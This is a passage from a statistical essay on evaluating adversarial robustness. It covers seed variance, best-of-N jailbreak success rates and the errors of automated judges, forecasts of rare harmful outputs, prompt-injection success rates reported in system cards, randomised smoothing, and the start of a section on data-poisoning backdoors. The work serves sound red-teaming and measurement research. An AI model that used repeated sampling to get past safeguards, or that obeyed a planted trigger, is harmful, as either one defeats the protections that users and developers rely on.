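For the digits, test noise is far too small to explain the spread, and the correlations confirm that nearly all of it comes from real differences between networks. For Mars, most of the observed spreads are only slightly larger than test noise alone would produce. The correlations suggest that the seed still has a real effect of about 4 to 6 points for most alteration sizes, but they are very imprecise because they come from only ten networks. The lowest correlation, 0.311, has an approximate 95% interval from −0.40 to 0.79.

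Le and Cao base their warning about lucky seeds on the weak Mars correlations, but a test of 50 images can give a weak correlation even when a seed's advantage is real. If each half had contained 1,000 images of the same kind, the expected correlation would have been about 0.90 instead of 0.311. The low correlation may be due more to the small number of test images than to the networks.

They also doubt that adding test images would reduce the variance in certified robustness much. The table supports this doubt for the digits, but for Mars at a size of 0.0006, a large enough test set would remove about half of the variance.

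### Spreads in adversarial training

Adversarial training, a widely used defence for image classifiers, produces much smaller spreads. The developer alters training images to fool the model and trains the model to label the altered images correctly.

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, proposed ADR, a method that changes the training labels. It labels an altered picture of a cat with some probability on similar classes, rather than as simply a cat. A running average of the model itself determines the proportions. Wu and colleagues trained a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 five times with ADR and five times without, and attacked every model with 100 steps of projected gradient descent.

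Without ADR, robust accuracy ranged from 52.28% to 52.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. With ADR, it ranged from 54.73% to 55.13%, with a standard deviation of 0.13. (These standard deviations are calculated by dividing by the number of runs. Dividing by one fewer, as is usual for a sample, gives 0.20 and 0.14.) The averages differ by 2.3 points with a standard error of 0.11, and the worst run with ADR beat the best run without it. The choice of test images adds a standard error of at most about 0.7 points if we treat the two sets of scores as independent, so the gain would still exceed three standard errors.

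Wu and colleagues also present the lower standard deviation as evidence that ADR is more stable, but five runs are too few to show this. If the two methods were equally variable, their standard deviations would differ by at least this ratio about half the time.

The reruns also help in judging other results in the same paper. On a larger network that already used two other improvements, adding ADR raised robust accuracy from 55.01% to 55.26%. If each figure comes from one training run and the spread is again 0.2 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.28 points. The gain of 0.25 points is then less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to the seed.

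Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, tested a defence called SNAP, which adds random noise to each image before the network processes it. They trained two versions four times each. Standard deviations of robust accuracy ranged from 0.29 to 0.83 points, depending on the version and attack type, and they summarise them as about 0.5. They repeated training only for the models with SNAP, so the spread of the baselines is unknown. SNAP roughly doubled robust accuracy against three types of alteration combined, in one case from 15.0% to 29.6%. Seed variation could explain a gain of that size only if the baselines varied far more between seeds than the models with SNAP.

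In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, the standard deviations over three runs were 0.2 to 0.7 points. Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the true standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, an observed value of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 4.4 points. With five runs, an observed value of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from 0.12 to 0.58 points.

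Steepness can't account for the whole gap between these figures and Le and Cao's. In the reruns by Wu and colleagues, accuracy without ADR fell from 82.4% on unaltered images to 52.6% with alterations of up to 8 on the 0–255 colour scale, or almost 4 points per unit on average. At that rate, a spread of 0.2 points corresponds to a shift of less than 1% in the alteration size, compared with about 14% for the digit networks. Adversarial training may well make robustness less dependent on the seed, but the studies also differ in their images, networks and measure of robustness, since Le and Cao counted proofs and the others counted failed attacks. A better test would be to train ten networks with a robust method and ten without it on the same images, and verify all of them on several thousand test images.

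### Why the spread can be smaller than the binomial error

For a robust accuracy of 52.6% on 10,000 images, the binomial standard error is 0.5 points, more than twice the spread that Wu and colleagues found between training runs. Patil and colleagues attacked only the first 1,000 test images, so their binomial standard error is about 1.5 points, which also exceeds their largest spread of 0.83 points.

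This happens because every model was tested on the same images, whereas the binomial formula allows for a new draw of images. Suppose 5,260 images were so easy that every model classified them correctly under attack, and the other 4,740 were so hard that none did. The score would then be 52.6% for every seed, and the spread would be zero.

Real images are less clear-cut. Let $q_i$ be the share of seeds whose model stays correct on image $i$, and let $\bar q$ be the average of these shares over the $n$ images. The binomial variance then splits into two parts:

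$$\frac{\bar q(1-\bar q)}{n} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-\bar q)^2.$$

The sum containing $q_i(1-q_i)$ measures how much models from different seeds disagree about the same image. The sum containing $(q_i-\bar q)^2$ measures how much the images differ in difficulty, and it adds nothing to the spread across seeds when all models see the same images. A good seed may also make a model better on many images at once, which increases the spread. If this shared improvement is small, the spread will be below the binomial error. For the digit networks, the shared improvement was large enough to make the spread almost six times the binomial error.

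A spread of 0.2 points could arise even if all the models were equally robust on new images. We would expect this spread if, with each new seed, the model had an independent 50% chance of being correct on each of about 1,650 of the 10,000 images, and always had the same result on the rest.

### Variation on a test set and on the underlying population

Two models can therefore score differently on one test set and be equally good in general. Le and Cao credit this distinction to Jordan (2023), who studied ordinary accuracy, without an attacker. By their account, Jordan found that seeds that did better on one set of test data did no better on average on another. The correlation was only 3.1%, and accuracy over the underlying population of images hardly varied with the seed.

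In the notation of adversarial risk, variation over the population is the variance of $\rho(\theta_{A,s})$ across seeds $s$. This is the relevant quantity for someone who will train one model and use it on new inputs. Variation on a test set also includes chance disagreements about particular images. A researcher comparing two recipes on a benchmark needs to account for this added variation because it affects the published scores, even if it doesn't matter beyond the test set.

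Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's finding extends to certified robustness, since differences as large as theirs are unlikely to come from the choice of test images. The correlations between halves show that they are right for the digits. For Mars, the correlations are well above Jordan's 3.1% but mostly too low to rule out a large contribution from chance.

The small spreads alone don't show whether this extends to adversarial training, because a standard deviation of 0.2 points might be mostly real or mostly chance. Researchers who keep the result for each image can find out without training more models, by splitting the test set in half and correlating the runs' scores on the two halves, as Le and Cao did. They would need more than five runs, though, because a correlation from five points is almost meaningless.

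### The value of choosing the best of ten

Besides the objections to choosing the best seed, there is the practical question of how much a team would gain. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Allowing for luck with the test images, the expected lead on new inputs is

$$1.54\,\lambda\,\sigma_{\text{obs}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed standard deviation across seeds and $\lambda$ is again the share of the variance due to real differences.

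| Case | Observed spread (points) | Expected lead on the original test | Expected lead on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.007 | 28.9 | 44 | 44 |
| Mars, 0.0006 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Mars, 0.0009 | 11.8 | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | between 0 and 0.3 |

The figures for the digits are only approximate, because a lead of 44 points would take the best network to about 98%, where scores can't follow a bell curve. Even so, a team that needed a certified digit classifier and had only this recipe would gain a great deal from training ten networks. But adversarial training ten times to gain at most 0.3 points is rarely worth it. Training more than ten networks would add little, since the best of 100 is only about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

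A gain of 0.3 points can still affect a ranking. The two neighbouring RobustBench entries are 0.02 points apart. If each recipe's mean score equals its published score, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across seeds, retraining each model once would reverse the entries' order about 47% of the time. If one group had published the best of ten models and the other had trained only one, that selection alone would give the first group an expected lead of about 0.3 points, fifteen times the gap.

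A paper can report its best seed without meaning to. In the reruns by Wu and colleagues, the first run of each method has the same ordinary accuracy as the model in the main results, so it is probably that model. For both methods, the first run was also the most robust of the five. This could be a coincidence, and it hardly affects the comparison between the two methods, because the gap is 2.33 points between the first runs and 2.31 between the averages. It would matter more if someone compared one of the published scores with another method's average over several runs.

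### Initialisation as part of the recipe

*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* gives further evidence that the start of training matters. Most of its experiments are on graph neural networks, which classify items using the connections between them, such as citations between scientific papers. The attacker changes some of these connections. The paper also tests a simpler network trained on MNIST digits, using several standard schemes for setting the initial weights. The schemes gave similar ordinary accuracy, but under attack with alterations of size 0.1, the best and worst differed by about 60 percentage points.

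Differences between initialization schemes are an effect of the training recipe rather than the seed, because the developer chooses the scheme. A scheme specifies how to draw the initial weights, for example from a bell curve of a certain width, and the seed determines which particular weights are drawn. The experimenters published only averages over their ten runs, so their results show large differences between schemes but not the spread between seeds within a scheme.

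Their theory also concerns the scheme more than the seed. For a network with $T$ layers after $t$ passes through the training data, they prove that the expected change in the network's output under the worst alteration of size $\epsilon$ is at most

$$\gamma = \epsilon \prod_{i=1}^{T}\left(2^{t}\,\|W_0^{(i)}\| + 2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\right),$$

where $\|W_0^{(i)}\|$ is the size of the initial weights in layer $i$ and $\|W_*^{(i)}\|$ is the size of the weights that training converges towards. Larger initial weights give a weaker guarantee. But if a layer has 10,000 weights drawn from the same bell curve, their overall size typically varies by less than 1% from one seed to another. The initial-weight term therefore can't explain a large difference between seeds, although the final weights might. The bound is also extremely loose, because $2^t$ is about $10^{30}$ after 100 passes. The experimenters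 give a tighter version for small training steps, but the formula is more useful for showing which way robustness should change than for predicting by how much.

The study suggests one possible cause of the spread in Le and Cao's experiment. As training went on, the graph networks' accuracy under attack peaked and then declined, while their ordinary accuracy levelled off. If the digit networks behaved the same way, seeds that took longer to reach 99.4% could have ended up less robust because they trained for longer.

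In adversarial training, when training stops can matter more than the seed. One of the models without ADR in Wu and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 48.81% under AutoAttack at its best point in training and 43.19% at the end of the same run. The difference of 5.6 points is almost 30 times the standard deviation across seeds. Spreads of 0.2 points across seeds therefore apply only to training recipes that include a rule for choosing when to stop.

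### Reporting the mean, the worst seed or every seed

To compare recipes, researchers should report each recipe's mean and the standard error of the difference. They should also report the standard deviation for readers who plan to train a single model.

The mean is less suitable when a single weak model can cause serious harm. For example, if a company trains a separate malware detector for each customer, an attacker who can find out which detector is weakest and choose which customer to target will attack that one. If the company instead retrains one detector every month, an attacker who can wait will attack in a month when it is weak. In both cases, the worst seed is closer than the mean to what the attacker will exploit.

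The worst score across seeds depends on how many models the researcher trained. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of ten is 1.54 below. A researcher who trains more models will therefore tend to report a lower minimum for the same recipe, so a fair comparison needs the same number of seeds for each method. A new model may also score below the reported minimum. If training runs are independent and ties are negligible, the chance that the next model will be worse than the worst of $k$ earlier ones is $1/(k+1)$, whatever the shape of the distribution. This chance is one in four after three runs and one in 11 after ten.

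Some training methods fail suddenly, and neither the mean nor the standard deviation describes their results well. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* examines one such failure, catastrophic overfitting. To save time, developers sometimes train against a one-step attack. The model can then learn to resist this attack but have almost no robustness against stronger ones. In several of the paper's experiments, robust accuracy was 0%. If a method had a one-in-five chance of collapsing in any run, three runs would show no collapse about half the time. If one of ten runs collapsed, nine models could score 60% and one 0%, and no model would score near the average of 54%.

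With so few runs, the simplest solution is to publish the score for every seed. The table of individual runs by Wu and colleagues takes five lines and lets readers recalculate the standard deviation and see that the two methods' results don't overlap. Publishing the results for each image as well would let readers separate seed effects from test noise.

Training time limits how many seeds a team can run. At the speeds Wu and colleagues report, one run of basic adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes about four and a half hours on a single graphics processor for their smaller network and 32 hours for their larger one. Ten runs would take about two days for the smaller network and two weeks for the larger. A team that doesn't have enough compute to repeat runs of its largest model can report the spread for a smaller one, provided it says so. This gives readers some idea of the likely seed variation,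 although they can't assume the larger model has the same spread.

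## Systems that answer differently each time

A chatbot normally picks its words at random, so its scores vary even without retraining. Each prompt has a failure probability $p$, the chance that a randomly drawn answer counts as a failure. An evaluator who tries a prompt only once can miss a failure that an attacker might find by repeating it.

As with restarts of an attack, if attempts are independent and $p$ stays the same, the model gets through all $k$ of them with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

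$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a prompt has a 1% chance of causing a failure on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure is 39.5% after 50 attempts and 98% after 392. These figures assume that the attacker starts a new conversation each time. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer attempts.

### Two models with the same one-attempt rate

Suppose an evaluator tests two chatbots on the same 100 prompts. One, the patchy model, always fails on 20 of them and never on the other 80. The other, the even model, fails on each prompt with probability 0.2.

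| | Patchy model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate, one attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Share of prompts with a failure after 5 attempts | 20% | 67% |
| Share of prompts with a failure after 50 attempts | 20% | nearly 100% |
| Standard deviation of the one-attempt score if the test is rerun | 0 points | 4 points |

If one attempt per prompt produces 20 failures, the Wilson interval is 13% to 29% for both models. A second attempt on each prompt would show the difference between them, because the patchy model would fail twice on 20 prompts, while the even model would fail twice on about four and once on about 32.

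These two models are the extreme cases. If the average failure probability over a set of prompts is $\bar p$ and attempts are independent, the share of prompts with at least one failure after $k$ attempts is between $\bar p$ and $1-(1-\bar p)^k$. The failure rate from one attempt per prompt isn't enough to narrow this range.

### Best of 392 against a single attempt

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixes the two quantities. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported a success rate of 0.89 for their attack on Llama 2, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, compared with 0.31 for an established attack. For each prompt, the new attack collected 392 answers, eight from each of 49 configurations of the model, and a scoring model picked the one to be judged. The established attack got one answer per prompt. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being a success, 392 answers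 would almost certainly include one, so the two rates don't show which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands are worth comparing, and a best-of-392 rate and a one-attempt rate don't meet it. To make the rates comparable, they suggest giving the established attack 392 tries too, using the intermediate versions it generates anyway. The second condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its estimand accurately, which depends on the prompts and the judge.

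Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much repetition alone raises the success rate. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attacks, each allowed about 50 tries per prompt, with a baseline that sent each of the 160 original prompts once. On one version of Llama 2, the baseline had a success rate of 31% and the best attack reached 88%, but most of the attacks scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent this model the original prompts 50 times each, with its randomness set high, and reached 83%. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges, and with 160 prompts the interval around 83% runs from 76% to 88%. Still, a paper that allows its attack 50 tries per prompt should use a baseline that also sends each unchanged prompt 50 times.

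In a further experiment, both the patchy and even models appeared within one system. As the experimenters raised the randomness of Llama 2's answers, the one-attempt success rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest settings, but the best-of-49 rate climbed. Many prompts that had almost never failed became slightly more likely to fail, while others became less likely to. Suppose half the prompts fail with probability 40% and half never fail. The average is 20%, and after 49 attempts half the prompts have produced a failure. If the probabilities change to 35% and 5%, the average is still 20%, but the share of prompts that have produced a failure after 49 attempts rises to 96%.

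Rankings of attacks can therefore depend on $k$. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher success rate by fifteen attempts. A threat model for a system that answers differently each time has to state how many attempts the attacker gets, because otherwise there is no single success rate to estimate.

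### Judge error

Flawed prompts can make a measurement invalid before the model answers them. The 160 supposedly harmful prompts from Chu and colleagues included ten on political activities, meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these ten against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two, so a high success rate on such prompts is poor evidence of danger.

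The judge adds errors of its own. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, meaning the share of answers that are harmful by the intended standard. The judge's true-positive rate, $\mathrm{TPR}$, is the share of harmful answers that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate, $\mathrm{FPR}$, is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected value of the measured rate is then

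$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%. The judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on one system's answers, and 0.9 and 0.3 on the other's. It is right about 80% of the answers from each system, but the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. With enough prompts, this 14-point difference would be statistically significant, although the systems are equally safe. Judges do err more on some models than others. In tests of one attack, the judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

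An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for $\alpha$:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

The correction widens the error bar. Suppose the judge counts 600 of 1,000 independent answers as successes, which gives an interval of ±3 points. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the corrected rate is 50%, and dividing by the difference between the TPR and the FPR, 0.6, widens the interval to ±5 points. If the evaluator estimated the two error rates from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers labelled by hand, the interval grows to about ±10 points. In that case, labelling more answers would help more than running more prompts.

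### One hundred answers, three judges

The judge matters even more when one success among many answers is enough to count an attack as successful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to a version of Llama 2. When they sent each request once, none of their three judges found a success. They then collected 100 answers to each request, using the default randomness setting of a popular program for running language models.

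| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Keyword rule (no listed refusal phrase in the answer) | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model with written scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal check by a person | about 42% |

The keyword rule counted incoherent answers as successes because they contained no refusal. The usual intervals don't account for this disagreement between the keyword rule and the language model. For 50 requests, the Wilson interval is 93% to 100% under the keyword rule and 37% to 63% under the language model, so a reader who saw only one interval would not know how much the result depended on the judge. The informal check suggests that the language model was closer to the truth, but it rests on one person's judgment, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment.

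The results also give reason for caution when a single-attempt test finds no failures. Zero failures in 50 requests gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the average failure probability. A 1% failure probability on every request is well within that bound, but would produce at least one failure on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each.

In their main benchmark, the same judges disagreed about which attacks work. One attack ranked first of eight under the keyword rule, with 144 successes in 150 cases, but last under the language model, with 4. The experimenters read 50 of the answers to this attack and found that 31 merely repeated the request in English.

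The formula for $k$ attempts explains why repetition magnifies false positives. Suppose a system never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, independently each time. With one attempt per prompt, the measured success rate is 1%. With 50 attempts, it is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39.5\%,$$

and with 392 attempts it is 98%. False negatives do less harm because the judge gets other chances to notice a failure. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and the true failure probability is 0.1% per attempt, the share of prompts with a real failure after 50 attempts is 5%, but the measured share is 42%.

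The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge makes the same mistake every time on 1% of the prompts and none on the rest, the measured rate stays at 1% after any number of attempts. The judge's accuracy on single answers doesn't show which case applies, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the judge on the whole procedure, including the selection of the best answer. For a best-of-50 test, a practical safeguard is to have a person read the flagged answers to each prompt until they find a real failure. If the person is reliable, this removes the false positives, but it doesn't catch failures that the judge missed.

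### An interval for the rate after k attempts

If an evaluator makes exactly $k$ attempts on each prompt, the result for each prompt is whether any attempt produced a failure. The intervals for proportions apply to these results, with the number of prompts as the sample size. If 60 of 100 prompts produce a failure within 50 attempts, the interval is about ±10 points. Treating all 5,000 answers as independent tests would give ±1.4 points, which is far too narrow.

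An evaluator who has made more than $k$ attempts per prompt can use the extra ones. If $s$ of $b$ attempts on a prompt succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-\binom{b-s}{k}\bigg/\binom{b}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes this estimator as unbiased but notes that it needs at least $k$ attempts on every prompt. For two successes in ten attempts and $k=5$, the estimator gives 78%. Substituting the observed rate of 0.2 into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 67%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

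The evaluator can put an interval on the average of these estimates over prompts with the cluster bootstrap, treating each prompt and all its attempts as one cluster. The resampling covers both the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers. For a one-attempt rate on independently drawn prompts, the usual binomial interval also covers both, because each prompt gives a single yes or no whether the uncertainty comes from the prompt or from the model. For 75 successes on 150 prompts, that interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Beyer and colleagues warn that random answers add noise beyond the binomial interval, but it is too narrow only when used for other quantities, such as the rate after 50 attempts or the rate on prompts of another kind.

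### Forecasts for many more attempts

A persistent attacker might make thousands of attempts, which is more than most evaluators can run on every prompt. Extrapolating from a smaller test requires an assumption about how failure probabilities are distributed across prompts, especially near zero. Prompts with failure probabilities of 25% and 75% will both almost certainly produce a failure within 50 attempts, so the difference between them hardly matters. Kazdan and colleagues therefore use most of their attempts on prompts that have rarely or never failed.

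They and Feng and colleagues both assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, here called $a$ and $b$. After fitting the curve to $n$ attempts per prompt, Feng and colleagues predict the success rate after a larger number $N$ by

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_N = 1-\left(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n\right)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat a},$$

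where $\mathrm{ASR}_n$ is the observed rate after $n$ attempts. If 60% of prompts have failed after 100 attempts and $\hat a$ is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, made from the results of 100, were off by 1.66 points on average. Inserting each prompt's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ gave an average error of 12.04 points, largely because this method treats a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts as perfectly safe.

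The remaining errors are mostly in the dangerous direction, with nine of the 12 forecasts too low. The worst forecast was 82.5%, compared with a true rate of 88.6%. Its standard deviation over five repetitions was only 1.7 points, so the spread between repetitions gave little indication of the six-point error.

They also calculate a confidence interval from the standard error of $\hat a$. If that standard error is 0.03 in the example, the interval for 1,000 attempts runs from 77% to 82%. But the calculation treats the observed 60% as exact. With 159 prompts, the 60% has a standard error of 3.9 points as an estimate for new prompts. This contributes about 1.9 points of standard error to the forecast, compared with 1.4 from the uncertainty in $\hat a$.

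No interval of this kind accounts for the choice of curve. A beta distribution gives every prompt some chance of failure, so the forecast always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If the model would never fail on half of the prompts, the true rate would level off at 50%. A hundred attempts per prompt can't distinguish these cases, because a prompt with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of producing no failures in that many attempts. Over 10,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one. Kazdan and colleagues also assume that attempts on the same prompt are independent and equally likely to fail, which excludes attackers who adapt.

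### Forecasts for many more prompts

A developer may worry less about one persistent attacker than about millions of different users. If prompt $i$ has failure probability $p_i$ and $n$ users each send one prompt, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, at least one failure will occur 63% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such risks from tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts. They estimated each prompt's failure probability $p$, took the ten highest, and converted each to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme-value theory suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly with the score for the riskiest prompts. They fitted that line and extended it to estimate the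 failure probability of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

Jones and colleagues mostly tested forecasts of the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who relied on one forecast would therefore need an error bar, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among future improvements.

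Their method also assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. They checked it for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. Extending the line to billions of prompts assumes that it stays straight in a range nobody has checked.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) later worked on measuring the small probabilities that such forecasts need. They first used brute force, drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests.

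| Model | Harmful answer when the model always picks the likeliest word | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many draws, a judge needs a very low false-positive rate. If false positives are independent, a rate of 0.01% would by itself flag 63% of requests. Only 17.9% of requests were flagged for Olmo-3-7B, so the rate there must have been below about 0.002%. That is reassuring, but a judge can make more mistakes on another model's answers.

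To avoid drawing 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful ones more often, and give each a weight to correct for the alteration. If $P(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $x$, $Q(x)$ is the altered copy's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $m$ answers is

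$$\hat p=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}\,h(x_j).$$

If the altered copy gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts for one thousandth. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered copy can produce every answer the original can. But if the copy rarely gives some type of harmful answer that the original gives, a small sample will probably miss it. The estimate and its error bar could then both be too small.

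They report that such estimates can accurately predict average and worst-case harm on unseen prompts. They also report that rewording a request, even with no intent to attack the model, could change the model's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. A forecast that is accurate for new prompts of the same kind may therefore fail when users phrase their requests differently.

### Success rates in system cards

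AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. Some report how often attacks succeed within several attempts, particularly attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. For Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, the attack success rate on an outside benchmark was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attack scenario had the same chance of success and attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The reported rates were lower, so the scenarios must have differed in difficulty, or repeated attempts on a scenario tended to fail together.

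The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, separates results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in one test of an agent that operates a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% after 200 with safeguards on. The sample size for these rates is the number of scenarios, regardless of how many attempts each received. The two 200-attempt rates match 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have used only 14 scenarios. If so, the Wilson intervals are 52% to 92% without safeguards and 33% to 79% with them, and the benefit of the safeguards would not be statistically significant.

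The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, but gives no interval. If the scenarios are independent and representative, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%. On a more general test, the article reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model.

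OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 uses a different measure, the success rate per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect attack attempts succeeded against the version called Sol in OpenAI's test environments. After 15 independent attempts on each scenario, the share of scenarios with at least one success could range from 3.8% to 44%, depending on how the successes are spread across them. Readers could not compare the 3.77% with Anthropic's 2.0% after 15 attempts even if both companies had used the same scenarios. Publishing the number of scenarios and the successes on each would let readers calculate the missing rates and intervals.

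### Randomised smoothing

Randomness can also be part of a defence. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn the votes into a certificate. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every colour value, and the procedure for one image is:

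1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify a much larger number of fresh copies, such as 100,000, and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. Calculate a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit, $\underline{p}$, for the probability that a noisy copy receives this label. The evaluator chooses the chance that the limit is too high, typically 0.1%.
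4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, certify the label within the distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}).$$

Otherwise, abstain.

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values.

An attacker who alters the image moves the centre of the noise. The old and new distributions of noisy copies overlap, which limits how much the votes can change. In the worst case, an alteration of size $d$ reduces the candidate's probability from $\underline{p}$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})-d/\sigma)$. The candidate still wins as long as $d$ is less than $R$, because this probability then stays above one half.

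Random sampling fails as a way to search for adversarial examples, but it works here because the sampled quantity is an average over noise. The mathematical argument then covers every alteration within the radius, including ones that no attack has tried. Step 2 needs fresh copies for the same reason that a selected seed needs to be tested on new images. Reusing the votes that picked the candidate would tend to make its count too high.

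The confidence limit affects the size of the certificate. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the candidate label. The observed 90% would give a radius of 0.64, but the lower limit of about 87% gives 0.56. Testing more copies can enlarge the certificate without changing the classifier. If every copy receives the candidate label, the radius is 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000.

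The 0.1% is the chance of an invalid certificate for each image. On a test set of 10,000 images, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average, which changes the certified share by at most 0.1 percentage points. Claiming that all 10,000 are valid requires a stricter limit. Allowing each image an error probability of 0.1% divided by 10,000 keeps the chance of any invalid certificate at or below 0.1%.

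The deployed system has the same problem as the chatbot, because it estimates the winning label from a limited number of noisy copies. The standard prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, and the evaluator can limit the chance of a wrong label to 0.1% per query. If the system draws new noise for each query, an attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times could have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

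## Security claims about the training process: poisoning and privacy

The one-model argument applies when the attacker targets a finished model. An attacker who poisons training data by inserting altered examples must act before anyone has chosen the training seed or trained the model. The same poisoned data may produce a backdoor with one seed and fail with another. The attacker's success is therefore a probability over training runs, which evaluators can estimate by training repeatedly with different seeds.

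### Eight successes in ten training runs

Let $a(\theta_s)$ be the share of test prompts on which the model trained from seed $s$ obeys the attacker's trigger, and let $t$ be the share that counts as a working backdoor. The attacker's chance of success is

$$\pi = \Pr_s\left[a(\theta_s) \ge t\right].$$

Suppose a researcher trains ten models on the same poisoned data with different seeds, and eight have a working backdoor. The estimate of $\pi$ is 80%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of about 44% to 97%.

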